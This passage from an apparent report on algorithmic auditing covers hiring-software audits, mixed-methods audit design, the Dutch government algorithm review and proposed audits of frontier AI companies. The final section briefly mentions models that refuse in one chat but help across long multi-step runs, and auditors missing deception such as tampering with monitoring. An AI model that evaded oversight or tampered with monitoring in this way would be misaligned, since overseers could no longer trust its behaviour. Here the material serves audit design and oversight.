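| Academics | Mostly measurement, with some interviews, surveys and workshops | Often unclear; press coverage and occasional reforms |
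| Journalists | Data analysis, scraping, donated data, interviews, documents | Regulatory action, lawsuits, reforms |
| Civil society groups | Interviews, forensic analysis, public records requests, campaigns | Lawsuits, moratoriums, withdrawals |
| Government bodies | Documents, interviews, testing | Fines, new standards |
| Law firms | Testimony, documents, legal research | Reforms and withdrawals, mainly through one firm |
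| Consultancies | Documents, assessment frameworks | Some influence on policy; otherwise unclear |
| Companies publishing reports on themselves | Interviews, consultation with experts and affected groups | Reforms and promises of reform |

Academics seldom asked for a particular change. Among abstracts on audits of a product, model or algorithm, 32.5% mentioned bias but only 14% mentioned accountability. Fifteen abstracts described "ecosystem audits", which also examine the people and institutions around a system. Six of these mentioned interviews, workshops or other qualitative methods, and about a third mentioned accountability.

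Birhane and colleagues, who examined ProPublica and The Markup, judged journalists' audits to be the most consequential. The two outlets' reporting helped bring about a US Department of Justice settlement that required Facebook to stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements. It also helped end the use of an algorithm for allocating livers that favoured rich, urban patients. Among civil society groups, the ACLU obtained a court order in Idaho that stopped an algorithm from cutting support for people with developmental disabilities.

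### Why the mix of methods may not be the cause

The groups that mixed methods saw results more often, but Birhane and colleagues used different methods to select each group. They searched conference proceedings systematically for academic papers, but outside universities they picked already prominent organisations. The comparison is therefore between ordinary conference papers and some of the best-known investigations in the field. Nobody counted the journalists' audits that led to no change. Some of the 341 academic papers are also about how to audit, so there was no company to reform.

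Impact is also easier to see for some groups of auditors than for others. News organisations record the effects of their stories, while the influence of an academic paper may take years to appear. Birhane and colleagues counted press coverage as an impact, which favours journalists.

The targets differed too, as journalists often start from a tip about a system that is already hurting people, while many academics study a public dataset that no single organisation is responsible for. Some auditors also have powers that others lack. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reads documents, interviews staff and runs tests. A university team could do the same if a company let it in, but it could not fine the company, as the regulator did when it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data.

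The law firms Foxglove, a non-profit, and AWO, a commercial firm, offer a useful comparison because both rely on legal analysis and earlier research. Foxglove took the British government to court over its algorithm for sorting visa applications and campaigned against the one that set A-level grades, and the government dropped both. There is little public record of what AWO's work for paying clients has achieved. Foxglove differs from AWO in whom it represents and in its readiness to sue. AWO may have achieved a good deal in private, so even this comparison is weak.

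Some audits led to change without combining methods. *Gender Shades* used output tests alone, and the companies it named improved their products. The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection used to train image classifiers, withdrew it after two researchers audited its contents. Consultancies often review documents and talk to interested groups, but few of their audits are known to have led to change.

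Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's target, the harms it investigates and its goals matter more than how the auditors carry it out, and that neither timing nor the type of auditor is decisive. These conclusions are based on the same hand-picked cases, so they are better read as informed judgements than as measured effects.

### Reading the code at pymetrics

Two 2020 audits of hiring software are worth comparing because the auditors used very different methods on similar products. Both teams were second-party auditors, hired by the vendors.

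pymetrics sold employers a set of 12 online games. Between 50 and 100 of an employer's successful staff would play them, and a model would then look for applicants who played in a similar way. Before releasing a model, the company tested it on past players whose sex and race it knew, and required an impact ratio of at least 0.80. Researchers at Northeastern University checked whether the software really enforced this rule. Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, describe what they did.

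The auditors read the source code and seven completed projects, five of which pymetrics had picked at random. They then tried to cheat by giving the software training data with too many players from one group, such as White men, to see whether it would release a biased model. The software either failed to produce a model or produced one that met the 0.80 threshold.

The researchers found that nothing in the code stopped an employee from releasing a model without testing it. To prevent this, pymetrics required one data scientist to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second to review it. The researchers thought this was reasonable protection. An auditor who looked only at the code would have missed this safeguard.

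They also examined how pymetrics handled missing results. When a player skipped part of a game, the software filled the gap with the median for all players. Black players had more gaps, so the software filled in more of their results. The researchers tried seven ways of filling gaps, and the median was the worst at reproducing real data. This hardly affected the impact ratio, however. The model they tested passed at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, so an employer that interviewed only the top tenth of players could not rely on that result.

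The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed an audit with a narrow scope. They had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of groups, such as Black women. They also did not examine whether the games predict job performance, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists.

### Interviewing people about HireVue

HireVue sold assessments that scored applicants on recorded video answers and games. Cathy O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, audited only their use in ranking applicants for early-career jobs. The highest-ranked applicants went on to an interview and the lowest-ranked were rejected. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the auditors read HireVue's documents and asked people how the algorithm could fail and how that would affect them. They spoke to HireVue's data scientists, lawyers and product staff, a client,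 a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates. The auditors did not test the models.

The interviews raised problems that a test of finished assessments could easily miss. Some people might never start an assessment because they dislike being judged by software, and HireVue could not identify them from its data. The company acknowledged in Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) that this might have built a hidden selection bias into all its data.

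The audit also prompted HireVue to examine the roughly 5% of videos that its software set aside for a person to score. The share set aside differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue began scoring these answers by algorithm, which closed the gap. ORCAA did not report whether the candidates then got better or worse scores, so it is unclear whether the change helped them.

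ORCAA listed 20 steps and accepted HireVue's word on the status of each. HireVue had completed four since the audit, five were in progress, and five were planned. The other six had been finished or under way before the audit began.

The best-known change, HireVue's removal of facial analysis from its models, was among those six. HireVue was already removing it when ORCAA arrived, so the audit cannot have started the process, though it may have hastened the decision. Fortune's headline nevertheless linked the two events. Birhane and colleagues point to another possible cause, a complaint that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaigning group, had made to the US Federal Trade Commission.

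### Different methods, similar objections

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* judged the pymetrics audit much more thorough and more transparent. The Northeastern researchers kept the right to publish anything they found except confidential code, data and documents, provided they first gave pymetrics 30 days to fix any problems. They did not tell the company in advance which tests they would run. pymetrics paid the university in full before the researchers delivered their findings. Wilson published the contract and the budget in *Algorithm Audits*.

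In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) still objected that pymetrics had funded the audit and agreed its limits, and that four of the resulting conference paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees, including the chief executive. They compared the audit to drug trials, where company funding is associated with favourable results even when the methods are sound. Companies can influence which questions researchers ask and which results they publish. The audit contract dealt with publication but let pymetrics help choose the questions.

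The researchers' own report and the joint paper also differ in how they describe the alternative models. In the report, the fairest model came from using a decision tree to fill gaps in the data, though it recognised fewer of the employer's successful staff (68% instead of 75%). In the joint paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues write that they found no alternative that outperformed the original "in terms of fairness or predictive performance". They may have meant that no model was better at both. They also state that pymetrics staff did not alter the audit's methods or results. Still, the joint paper is kinder to the company, and readers can compare the two accounts only because the researchers were free to publish their own.

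ORCAA had less control over publication. In *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live*, Appel (2021) told readers to download the report from HireVue, which required them to accept a nondisclosure agreement, according to Brookings. Referring to the one product it examined, ORCAA had written that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". In a press release, HireVue (2021) replaced "the" with its own name in brackets, which made the sentence seem to cover all its assessments. It also called the case "representative", although ORCAA had warned that it might not be. Liz O'Sullivan, another auditor, told The Markup that turning the analysis into marketing undermined the whole field.

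HireVue replied that its press release had made the limited scope clear, that it had been open to any type of audit, and that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case. This complicates the charge in *Outsider Oversight* that the company controlled the scope. O'Neil said she could not comment, so readers heard only HireVue's account of how the two sides agreed on the scope.

In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier, who runs the auditor-training organisation ForHumanity, went further and said that neither study was an audit, because the field lacked standards. Companies still overstate what auditors find. BABL AI, an audit firm, tested a hiring tool from the vendor Harver under New York's law, which sets no pass mark. The public summary accompanying BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) nevertheless presented compliance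 with the audit requirements as "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased".

The two audits are inconclusive as evidence about methods. The code audit gave much better grounds for believing its result, but it found little to fix. The interviews led to a longer list of changes, though nobody checked them. The Northeastern researchers also had university jobs, while ORCAA relied on client fees. Either team might have faced the same complaints if it had used the other's methods.

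### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Regulators in other fields have dealt with such conflicts for much longer. *Outsider Oversight* reviews what they have learned in finance, health care and environmental protection.

The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial of environmental auditing, which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran at industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a central fund instead of by the firms they audited, and plants under the new scheme also cut their pollution. This is rare evidence that changing how auditors work can reduce harm. But the scheme also assigned auditors at random and rechecked some of their readings, so payment alone may not explain the results.

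Studies of vehicle testing support the same conclusion. Car owners who can choose a testing station tend to avoid those that fail cars, and stations with more opportunities to sell other services pass more cars that should fail. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of factories and other suppliers found that inspectors were also more lenient with those they had inspected before. But forcing companies to change auditors has had mixed results because a new auditor has to learn how the business works.

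Independent auditors can still do poor work. Food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and in a randomised trial, training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. In finance, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects auditors, which has improved audits partly by driving weaker firms out of the market. AI auditors face no such inspections. According to Brookings, they also have less to fear from a mistake. Ernst & Young suffered badly when its client Wirecard turned out to be missing about $2 billion, but a company can sell discriminatory software for years without collapsing and damaging its auditor's reputation.

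Unannounced inspections of nursing homes gave better information about the quality of care, while announced visits could be better for identifying organisational problems. An AI auditor might likewise test a product without warning and arrange interviews in advance.

*Outsider Oversight* recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose auditors, or that a central fund pay them. It also recommends a register of results and an oversight board to set standards. A public register would have stopped HireVue from deciding who could read ORCAA's findings. The case for publishing results is less certain than the case against letting companies pay auditors. Some studies of restaurant and food inspections found that disclosure improved compliance, while others found no benefit. Most of this research measures whether audits were accurate and provides less evidence on whether anyone fixed the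 problems.

### How to tell the causes apart

The experiment proposed earlier for hiring systems would not show whether vendors act on the findings or whether it matters who pays the auditors. A regulator could test both by deciding at random, for each vendor in a large group, whether the auditors add interviews and observation to their tests, whether the vendor or a central fund chooses and pays them, and whether the vendor faces a penalty for missing a repair deadline. Six months later, a separate team would test the systems again without knowing which arrangement each vendor had.

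Suppose 40% of vendors would normally correct their most serious problem, and one of these changes raised that to 60%. The regulator would need about 200 audits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could use the same 200 to study all three changes, because every vendor would count in all three comparisons. But the effect of one change may depend on another. *Outsider Oversight* suggests, for example, that access may matter only when auditors are independent. To detect a dependence as large as the original effect, the regulator would need about four times as many audits.

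A cheaper study could use reforms that governments introduce in stages. If a city moved some vendors to a central fund a year before the rest, without changing the required methods, researchers could compare repairs in the two groups during that year. They would need a record of every completed audit, including those that vendors did not publish, and a second test of each system. Otherwise, a vendor that hid a bad result would look the same as one that had nothing to fix.

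## How to combine the methods in one audit

Auditors who want both statistics and qualitative evidence have to decide which to collect first, because the order affects what they look for and how far they can trust the result. Health and social researchers face the same decision in what they call mixed methods research. Lorenzini, Osorio-Galeano and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Guide to Achieve Rigor and Data Integration in Mixed Methods Research*, describe three basic designs:

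- An exploratory sequential design starts with qualitative work, which researchers use to decide what to measure.
- An explanatory sequential design starts with measurement, and researchers then use qualitative work to explain the results.
- A convergent design includes both kinds of work, and researchers compare the results.

*Guiding Principles for Using Mixed Methods Research in Software Engineering* (2024) describes a study with an exploratory design. Researchers interviewed 20 people about how safe they felt speaking up in software teams, then surveyed 423. The paper also notes that many articles in two software engineering journals mix methods without naming or justifying a design. In an audit, that omission can mislead readers, because a test that auditors planned after an interview is stronger evidence than the same test picked from a dozen they ran.

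### Interviews before tests

Suppose an employer uses a tool that ranks CVs and selects the highest-ranked applicants for interview. Over three months it selects 200 of 1,000 women and 210 of 1,000 men, an impact ratio of 0.95. An auditor who calculated only this ratio would report no sign of a disparity.

A second team of auditors talks to product staff before opening the records. A product manager explains that the tool uses a separate set of weights for senior vacancies, which the developers added because hiring managers wanted people with steady careers. The manager also gives the auditors a list of the vacancies that use these weights, since the auditors could not identify them from job titles alone. Before looking at the results, the auditors write in their plan that their main test will compare women and men who applied for senior vacancies.

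| Vacancies | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | Chance of a gap this wide if the tool treats both alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 30 of 400 (7.5%) | 60 of 500 (12.0%) | 0.63 | 2.5% |
| Other | 170 of 600 (28.3%) | 150 of 500 (30.0%) | 0.94 | 54% |
| All | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 210 of 1,000 (21.0%) | 0.95 | 58% |

To get the 2.5%, the auditors compare the gap with the variation they would expect from luck. The tool selected 90 of the 900 senior applicants, or 10%. If it treated women and men alike, the typical chance difference between their rates would be

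√(0.10 × 0.90 × (1/400 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.020

The actual difference is 0.045, about 2.2 times as large. This multiple is called *z*, and a *z* of 2.2 or more in either direction occurs by chance about 2.5% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.025).

The overall ratio is higher than the ratio for either type of job because 60% of the women applied for the other jobs, where the tool selects far more people, but only 50% of the men did. If women had applied in the same proportions as men, and their success rate in each type of job had stayed the same, the overall ratio would have been about 0.85.

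Anyone with the records and the list of senior vacancies could have calculated the gap without the interview. But the interview gave the auditors a reason to look for it before they saw any results, a way to divide the vacancies into groups, and a possible explanation.

### Why a planned test counts for more

Auditors usually treat a result as statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05. The senior gap meets that threshold as a single planned test. If the auditors had skipped the interview and divided the records in ten ways, such as by age, region, department and working hours, they would have run ten tests. If those tests were independent, the chance of finding at least one "significant" gap would be about 40% even if the tool treated every group equally, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

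A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For ten tests, *p* must be below 0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005, and the senior gap does not meet that threshold. The applicants and the ratio are the same in both audits, but the auditors who tried ten divisions were more likely to find a striking result by chance.

The correction can be too strict when the divisions overlap, for instance if nearly all senior jobs are also full-time. A gap that is not significant after the correction may still be real, so the auditors should treat it as a lead and test it on new applicants. If the true rates are 7.5% and 12%, another 900 senior applicants would give them only about a 61% chance of a significant result. They would need about 1,400 for an 80% chance.

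Even the planned result is fragile. If the auditors count the overall comparison as another test, the threshold falls to 0.025 and the senior gap narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.0253). The 95% confidence interval for the senior ratio runs from about 0.41 to 0.95, so the true ratio could be above 0.80.

The auditors must also make their prediction without relying on the data they will use to test it. If the product manager had already seen a chart of the senior gap, testing the same records would only reproduce what the chart showed. Auditors can reduce this risk by dating their plan, asking interviewees which figures they have seen, and testing records from a later period.

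### Tests first, or both at once

Interviewing first makes sense when the auditors know little about the system. The contextual audit of motion capture followed this order, as does the 2020 framework for first-party audits. But auditors who already have a suspicious number, perhaps from a published report, can start with that and then interview people to find out what produced it.

The auditors can then use the figures to decide whom to interview. *Inpatient non-communicable disease patterns and influencing factors at two tertiary hospitals*, a plan for a study in New Zealand and China, uses unexpected results and outliers to choose interviewees and refine the questions. In the CV audit, the auditors might speak to recruiters who fill senior posts and to women whom the tool ranked just below the cut-off. The auditors should ask how the tool handles senior vacancies before mentioning the gap,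 because most people can think of a plausible reason for a number they have just seen. They should still test any reason the interviewees offer.

When auditors use technical and qualitative methods at the same time, one pair can test the records while another interviews staff, and neither pair sees the other's results until both have written up their own. If the product manager suspects a problem with senior vacancies and the tests separately find a gap there, each result makes the other more credible. The agreement adds little if the manager's opinion comes from the same records. This design is also less efficient, because the testers may spend days on comparisons they would have skipped after one conversation with staff.

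### Finding the cause and a remedy

Once the auditors have found the senior gap, a developer can help them work out which variable causes it. The developer changes one variable at a time, rescores the same 900 applicants and selects the top 90.

| Version of the senior scoring | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 30 of 400 | 60 of 500 | 0.63 |
| Ignore distance from the office | 31 of 400 | 59 of 500 | 0.66 |
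| Ignore degree subject | 32 of 400 | 58 of 500 | 0.69 |
| Count total years in management instead of unbroken years | 38 of 400 | 52 of 500 | 0.91 |

The tool gives credit for unbroken years in management, so a manager who took a year's leave loses the credit for everything before it. Counting total years removes most of the gap. If the developer retrained the model instead of adjusting the score, another variable, such as the number of past employers, might recreate the gap. The auditors therefore need to test the version the company will use.

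A lawyer then asks whether unbroken service is related to the job. The hiring managers' preference for steady careers explains why the developers added the variable, but does not show that people with unbroken careers manage better. Suppose the employer has performance ratings for 200 senior managers, and total years predict the ratings as well as unbroken years do. The employer would then struggle to defend the current version, because a less harmful alternative serves the same purpose. If unbroken years predicted the ratings better, the lawyer would have to judge whether the improvement justified the gap, as in the dispute over Upstart's lending model. The ratings are limited evidence, since they cover only people the employer hired and may reflect supervisors' prejudices.

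The company adopts the version that counts total years, and the auditors retest it on 1,400 new senior applicants. They don't reuse the original 900, because the developer chose the new version by its results on those people. This time the tool selects 56 of 620 women and 78 of 780 men, a ratio of 0.90. The ratio is encouraging, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.25, so a substantial gap could remain. The auditors should keep adding new applicants to the comparison before they call the problem solved.

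The retest should also cover the recruiters' decisions, because a better ranking will not help women applying for senior posts if recruiters keep rejecting those with career breaks. According to *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, aerospace auditors look for faults at the level where they occur, so they test the whole system to find system-level faults.

### When the evidence conflicts

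Moffatt, White and colleagues describe a conflict of this kind in *Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (2006). They ran a small randomised trial in Newcastle, England, of advice on claiming welfare benefits, with 126 people aged 60 or over. Standard questionnaires showed almost no effect on health or social life, but interviews with 25 of the participants suggested wide-ranging improvements, such as better food, easier travel and "peace of mind".

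The researchers considered six ways to explore the difference. They asked whether the two methods addressed different questions, whether each part of the study was sound, whether the two groups of people were comparable, whether more data would help, how the advice had worked in practice, and whether both methods had measured the same outcomes.

These checks suggested several explanations. The trial was too small to detect any but large differences, and the questionnaires may have suited older people poorly. At the first follow-up after their benefits assessment, 14% of those entitled to money had not begun to receive it, and the rest had received it for an average of two months. By the time of the later interviews, almost all the interviewees had been receiving benefits for at least 17 months. The interviews also contradicted the questionnaires less than they first seemed to. The money had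 made interviewees' lives easier but had not made them healthier, and they all thought that extra money would not cure their existing illnesses.

Auditors can ask similar questions when interviews and logs disagree. Suppose two recruiters in the CV audit say that they read every senior application, including those the tool did not select, and that its ranking therefore cannot harm anyone. The tool's log shows that they opened only 40 of the 810 unselected CVs. The auditors should first check that the log and the interviews cover the same period, then ask whether recruiters download CVs and read them elsewhere. They could also watch a recruiter fill a new vacancy. The answer affects the remedy, because correcting the tool's weights may change little if the recruiters do read everything.

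*Farming system dynamics and sustainability pathways in three districts of Jimma zone*, a study in Ethiopia, compares survey results with what people said in interviews and group discussions. When the two contradict each other, the researchers re-examine both, and if the contradiction remains, they drop the claim or keep it with a written caveat. Dropping the claim would be dangerous in an audit, because staff could remove an unwelcome finding by denying it. Auditors should instead report both accounts and say what evidence would resolve the contradiction.

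### Keeping a record of the evidence

To show readers how they reached each conclusion, auditors can use what Lorenzini and colleagues call a joint display, a table that sets statistical and qualitative findings side by side. *Electronic screen technology use and connection to nature in Canadian adolescents* provides useful labels for each pair: full agreement, partial agreement, dissonance (the findings disagree) and silence (one method produced nothing on the subject). The CV audit's record might look like this:

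| Claim | Statistics and logs | Interviews and documents | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool selects women less often for senior jobs | Ratio of 0.63, *p* ≈ 0.025, planned test | Product manager confirms separate weights but has not seen results by sex | Partial agreement |
| Counting only unbroken years causes most of the gap | Ratio rises to 0.91 when the tool counts total years | Design note says the tool should favour steady careers | Full agreement |
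| Recruiters read every senior CV | Log shows they opened 40 of 810 unselected CVs | Two recruiters say they read all of them | Dissonance; auditors will observe a new vacancy |
| The tool discourages some women from applying | No data on people who did not apply | A women's professional network reports complaints | Silence; auditors draw no conclusion |

Each entry should also list the file, date and tool version, so that another auditor can repeat the calculation or find the passage in the transcript. If an interviewee needs anonymity, the auditors can publish the person's role and keep the name in a restricted file.

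The label "silence" keeps readers from mistaking missing evidence for a sign that nothing is wrong. But auditors should not require two kinds of evidence for every claim. A line of code that discards every applicant over 60 proves that the program contains that rule, even if no interviewee mentions it.

### The Impact-AI method

*Impact Matters!* describes a much fuller interview procedure, the Impact-AI method, which Theresa Züger, Laura State and Lena Winter developed at Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society with Greenpeace and another campaigning organisation. They designed it mainly for projects that claim to serve the public interest or sustainability, such as tools for tracking endangered species, but auditors can adapt it to other systems.

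The project's owners must first agree to take part. The auditors then read public material and ask for funding details, earlier audits, and technical documents on the model and data. They also speak to independent experts in the field and adapt their questions to the project.

At least four interviews follow, covering 68 topics and 218 questions in total. An organisational lead answers questions about how the team runs the project and about its social, environmental and economic effects. A technical lead then answers questions about the model and data. The auditors may also interview users or affected people, but the method does not always require this.

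Afterwards, the auditors sort passages from the transcripts and documents under 32 assessment criteria. Each criterion has a question, and the method specifies which interview questions are relevant to it. The auditors rate the answers on a five-point colour scale from green to red. Readers can therefore trace a rating back to the answers behind it, much as they could with the CV audit's record.

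The method would be a good way to choose what to test. In its technical interview, auditors ask which factors might make a model's performance vary, which could have brought up the separate weights for senior vacancies. But the ratings depend heavily on what the project's staff say, so a team might score well by describing fairness checks that nobody outside the team has repeated. The researchers plan to add experiments on models and data where they can get access. They had completed two audits when they submitted the paper and planned to audit 15 projects, so it is too early to say whether the method changes how AI projects operate.

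### The Dutch review of nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which checks the Dutch government's spending and policies, has used a broader procedure on systems that affect millions of people. It published an auditing framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) and applied it to nine government systems the following year. The full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), is in Dutch, and *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) summarises it in English.

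Four of the framework's five parts contain questions: eight on governance, 24 on the model and data, 15 on privacy, and a set on IT management. The fifth part, ethics, has no separate questions because the framework attaches its ethical principles to questions in the other parts. Auditors start with seven general questions, such as whether the system learns from data and whether it acts without human involvement. The answers determine which detailed questions apply.

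The auditors asked each agency to explain and document how it had limited each risk. At least two auditors assessed each system before discussing it with the whole team. They rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective safeguard meant a high risk unless the context or other measures reduced it. The agencies could respond to the drafts and supply more documents before the auditors completed their assessments.

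Three of the nine systems met the requirements. One matches traffic fines to vehicle owners, another helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, and the third alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments. The other six fell short, though for three of them the main problem was IT management, such as not knowing whether only authorised staff could change the algorithm. The Court of Audit chose systems where it expected problems, so the two-thirds failure rate can't be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms.

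The treatment of nationality shows why auditors need legal as well as technical knowledge. An earlier system had used nationality to help choose which benefit applications staff would check, and the data protection authority found this discriminatory. But the Court of Audit accepted that the rent benefit system had to check whether an applicant was Dutch or had a residence permit, because the law makes this a condition of payment. An auditor who searched only for sensitive variables would have flagged both systems.

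The review relied on documents, interviews and what auditors observed during the interviews. The auditors could usually inspect the models, but the report describes no output tests of their own. Most of the agencies had not checked for bias either, so the auditors could say only that they could not rule it out. For example, the agency responsible for identity documents used a supplier's software to judge the quality of passport photographs, and its contract did not let it see which features the software considered. The auditors learned from the interviews and documents that the agency could not check for discrimination, but not whether the software rejected some groups' photographs more often. They could have tested this without seeing inside the software by submitting a balanced set of photographs, as *Gender Shades* did.

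The police used past crime records to predict where and when incidents were likely. If officers had watched some neighbourhoods more closely, the predictions could repeat that pattern. The auditors identified this risk but did not measure whether it had happened. An output test alone would have been hard to interpret because crime records, like the arrest data in ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, reflect policing as well as crime. To separate the two, auditors would need patrol records and probably interviews with officers.

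The responsible minister asked the departments' own information and privacy officers whether the departments could safely keep using the six systems. The officers said they could for the time being, while the agencies corrected the problems. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". Some of the other agencies also disputed the Court's conclusions.

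### Who does the work

van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, describe what their colleagues at the Court of Audit have learned since. Developers often work separately from the rest of an agency, so they may not hear what the agency needs, and lawyers and managers may not understand the developers' decisions. Weak governance also tends to cause problems elsewhere. If nobody monitors a system's performance, for example, the agency often has no evidence that it controls the model's risks. One project leader said of the specialists on an audit team, "Not one of the domains has the whole picture."

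The CV audit would need an interviewer, a statistician, someone who understands the software, and an employment lawyer. One auditor can fill two of these roles, but somebody has to make sure the specialists use each other's findings. The statistician needs the list of senior vacancies before choosing a test, and the lawyer needs the results for each version of the tool before judging the alternatives.

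The vendor's product manager and developers provide evidence, and the auditors have to check their work. When the developer scores the applicants again, the auditors should write the instructions and repeat some of the calculations themselves. The audit's lawyer should not be the one who would defend the company in court. Letting the company comment on a draft, as the Dutch auditors did, can catch factual mistakes, but the auditors should record what they changed and why.

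### Cost, and when a smaller audit is reasonable

Interviews need not take up most of an audit's time. If each took ten hours to prepare, conduct, transcribe and analyse, four interviews would take 40 hours, or 2% of the roughly 2,000 hours that auditors spent at AstraZeneca. Obtaining usable records and waiting for documents may take much longer. The auditee has to spend time too. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen mention one organisation where a small team was trying to complete more than 50 privacy assessments.

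A smaller audit is reasonable when the question is narrow, or when mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. If a vendor changes one setting in a tool that auditors recently examined in full, they might only rerun the earlier tests and ask product staff what else has changed. A tool that suggests which training videos employees might like does not need months of legal review.

Technical simplicity is a poor reason to audit a system less thoroughly. Seven of the nine Dutch systems were technically simple, and four of those still fell short. The Algemene Rekenkamer points out that simple algorithms can affect people as seriously as complex ones. A fixed set of rules has no training data to examine, so the technical work can be shorter, but a wrong rule can still deny someone their rent benefit.

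If money is short, one conversation with someone who knows how people use the tool is a sensible minimum before any test. It may take an hour, and in the CV audit it led the auditors to the comparison that mattered. Auditors on a small budget should then choose a few comparisons in advance and state in the report what they left out, such as interviews with rejected applicants.

Small employers may have too few applicants for statistics to help much. If the tool had selected 3 of 40 women and 6 of 50 men for senior jobs, the ratio would still be 0.63, but a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 48% of the time. The auditors could learn more by reading the scoring rules, submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break, and asking the recruiters why they passed over the women ranked just below the cut-off.

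## Audits of the companies that build the most capable AI models

To judge whether a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI is safe, auditors have to examine how it trains, secures and releases its models, as well as how a single model performs in a test. These companies run many models at once, including some that only their own staff use, and customers use the public ones for purposes that nobody listed in advance. An employer's hiring tool, by contrast, does one job, and auditors can get a list of the vacancies it handles.

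### The case for auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal with 48 authors, covers companies whose general-purpose AI is no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would verify a company's claims about itself, such as that it ran a certain safety test before a release. They would also compare its systems and practices with the law, industry practice and its own safety policies.

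The proposal covers four kinds of risk: misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as deleting important files; theft of models or data; and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. It does not cover discrimination, the main concern in audits of hiring and lending software. Separate assessments would cover how businesses use the models in particular settings.

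Their main argument is that auditors can be right about one system and wrong about the company. This can happen in four ways:

- Auditors test the public chatbot, while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards.
- Auditors test the right system, but the company later loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool.
- Each part is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help when other software has it work through a long series of steps.
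- The public service is well protected, but a thief could copy the model's weights from the company's servers and run it without any safeguards.

To avoid these mistakes, auditors would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware records matter because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If the training runs and services that a company disclosed account for only 80% of the work its chips did last quarter, auditors should ask about the other 20%, which might reflect a bookkeeping error or an undisclosed model.

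### Four levels of assurance

A company could call either a three-week test or a three-year inspection an audit, so *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts audits into four levels by how much confidence they justify.

| Level | Duration | What auditors could see | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, including its written reasoning; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
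| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Part of the models' internals; samples of training logs; some training data; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Problems in records they did not sample; long-running concealment |
| 3. High | Several years | All models, training data and detailed logs; any process; relevant internal messages | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
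| 4. Very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and chips | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Auditors at every level would combine tests with documents and interviews. At level 1, they would mostly take the company's word for how it trained the system. At level 2, they would repeat some of the company's own tests and ask staff whether a release had followed the written procedure. They would assume that nobody was trying to deceive them until the higher levels.

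The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It gives rough cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for a level 2 audit, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out what the proposal counts as one of the first level 1 audits, a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk. The proposal predicted that level 2 would become feasible by mid-2026, but that level 3 would take until at least early 2027 and level 4 until late 2027.

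It is reasonable to expect more confidence at each level, but nobody has yet tested this by auditing the same company at two levels. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess or certify AI, including METR and the AI Underwriting Company, and these organisations could gain work if the proposal succeeds.

### Keeping findings current

An audit of a frontier company can go out of date within days. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes matching how often something is checked to how quickly it changes. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release, once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the models for changes in behaviour or settings.

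Each finding would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety filters, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if one of them changed materially. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. A company that adjusts its filters every week would never hold a valid certificate if every adjustment counted, but dozens of changes below the threshold could add up to a different system. The authors acknowledge that the field has not agreed on a threshold.

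### Keeping auditors independent

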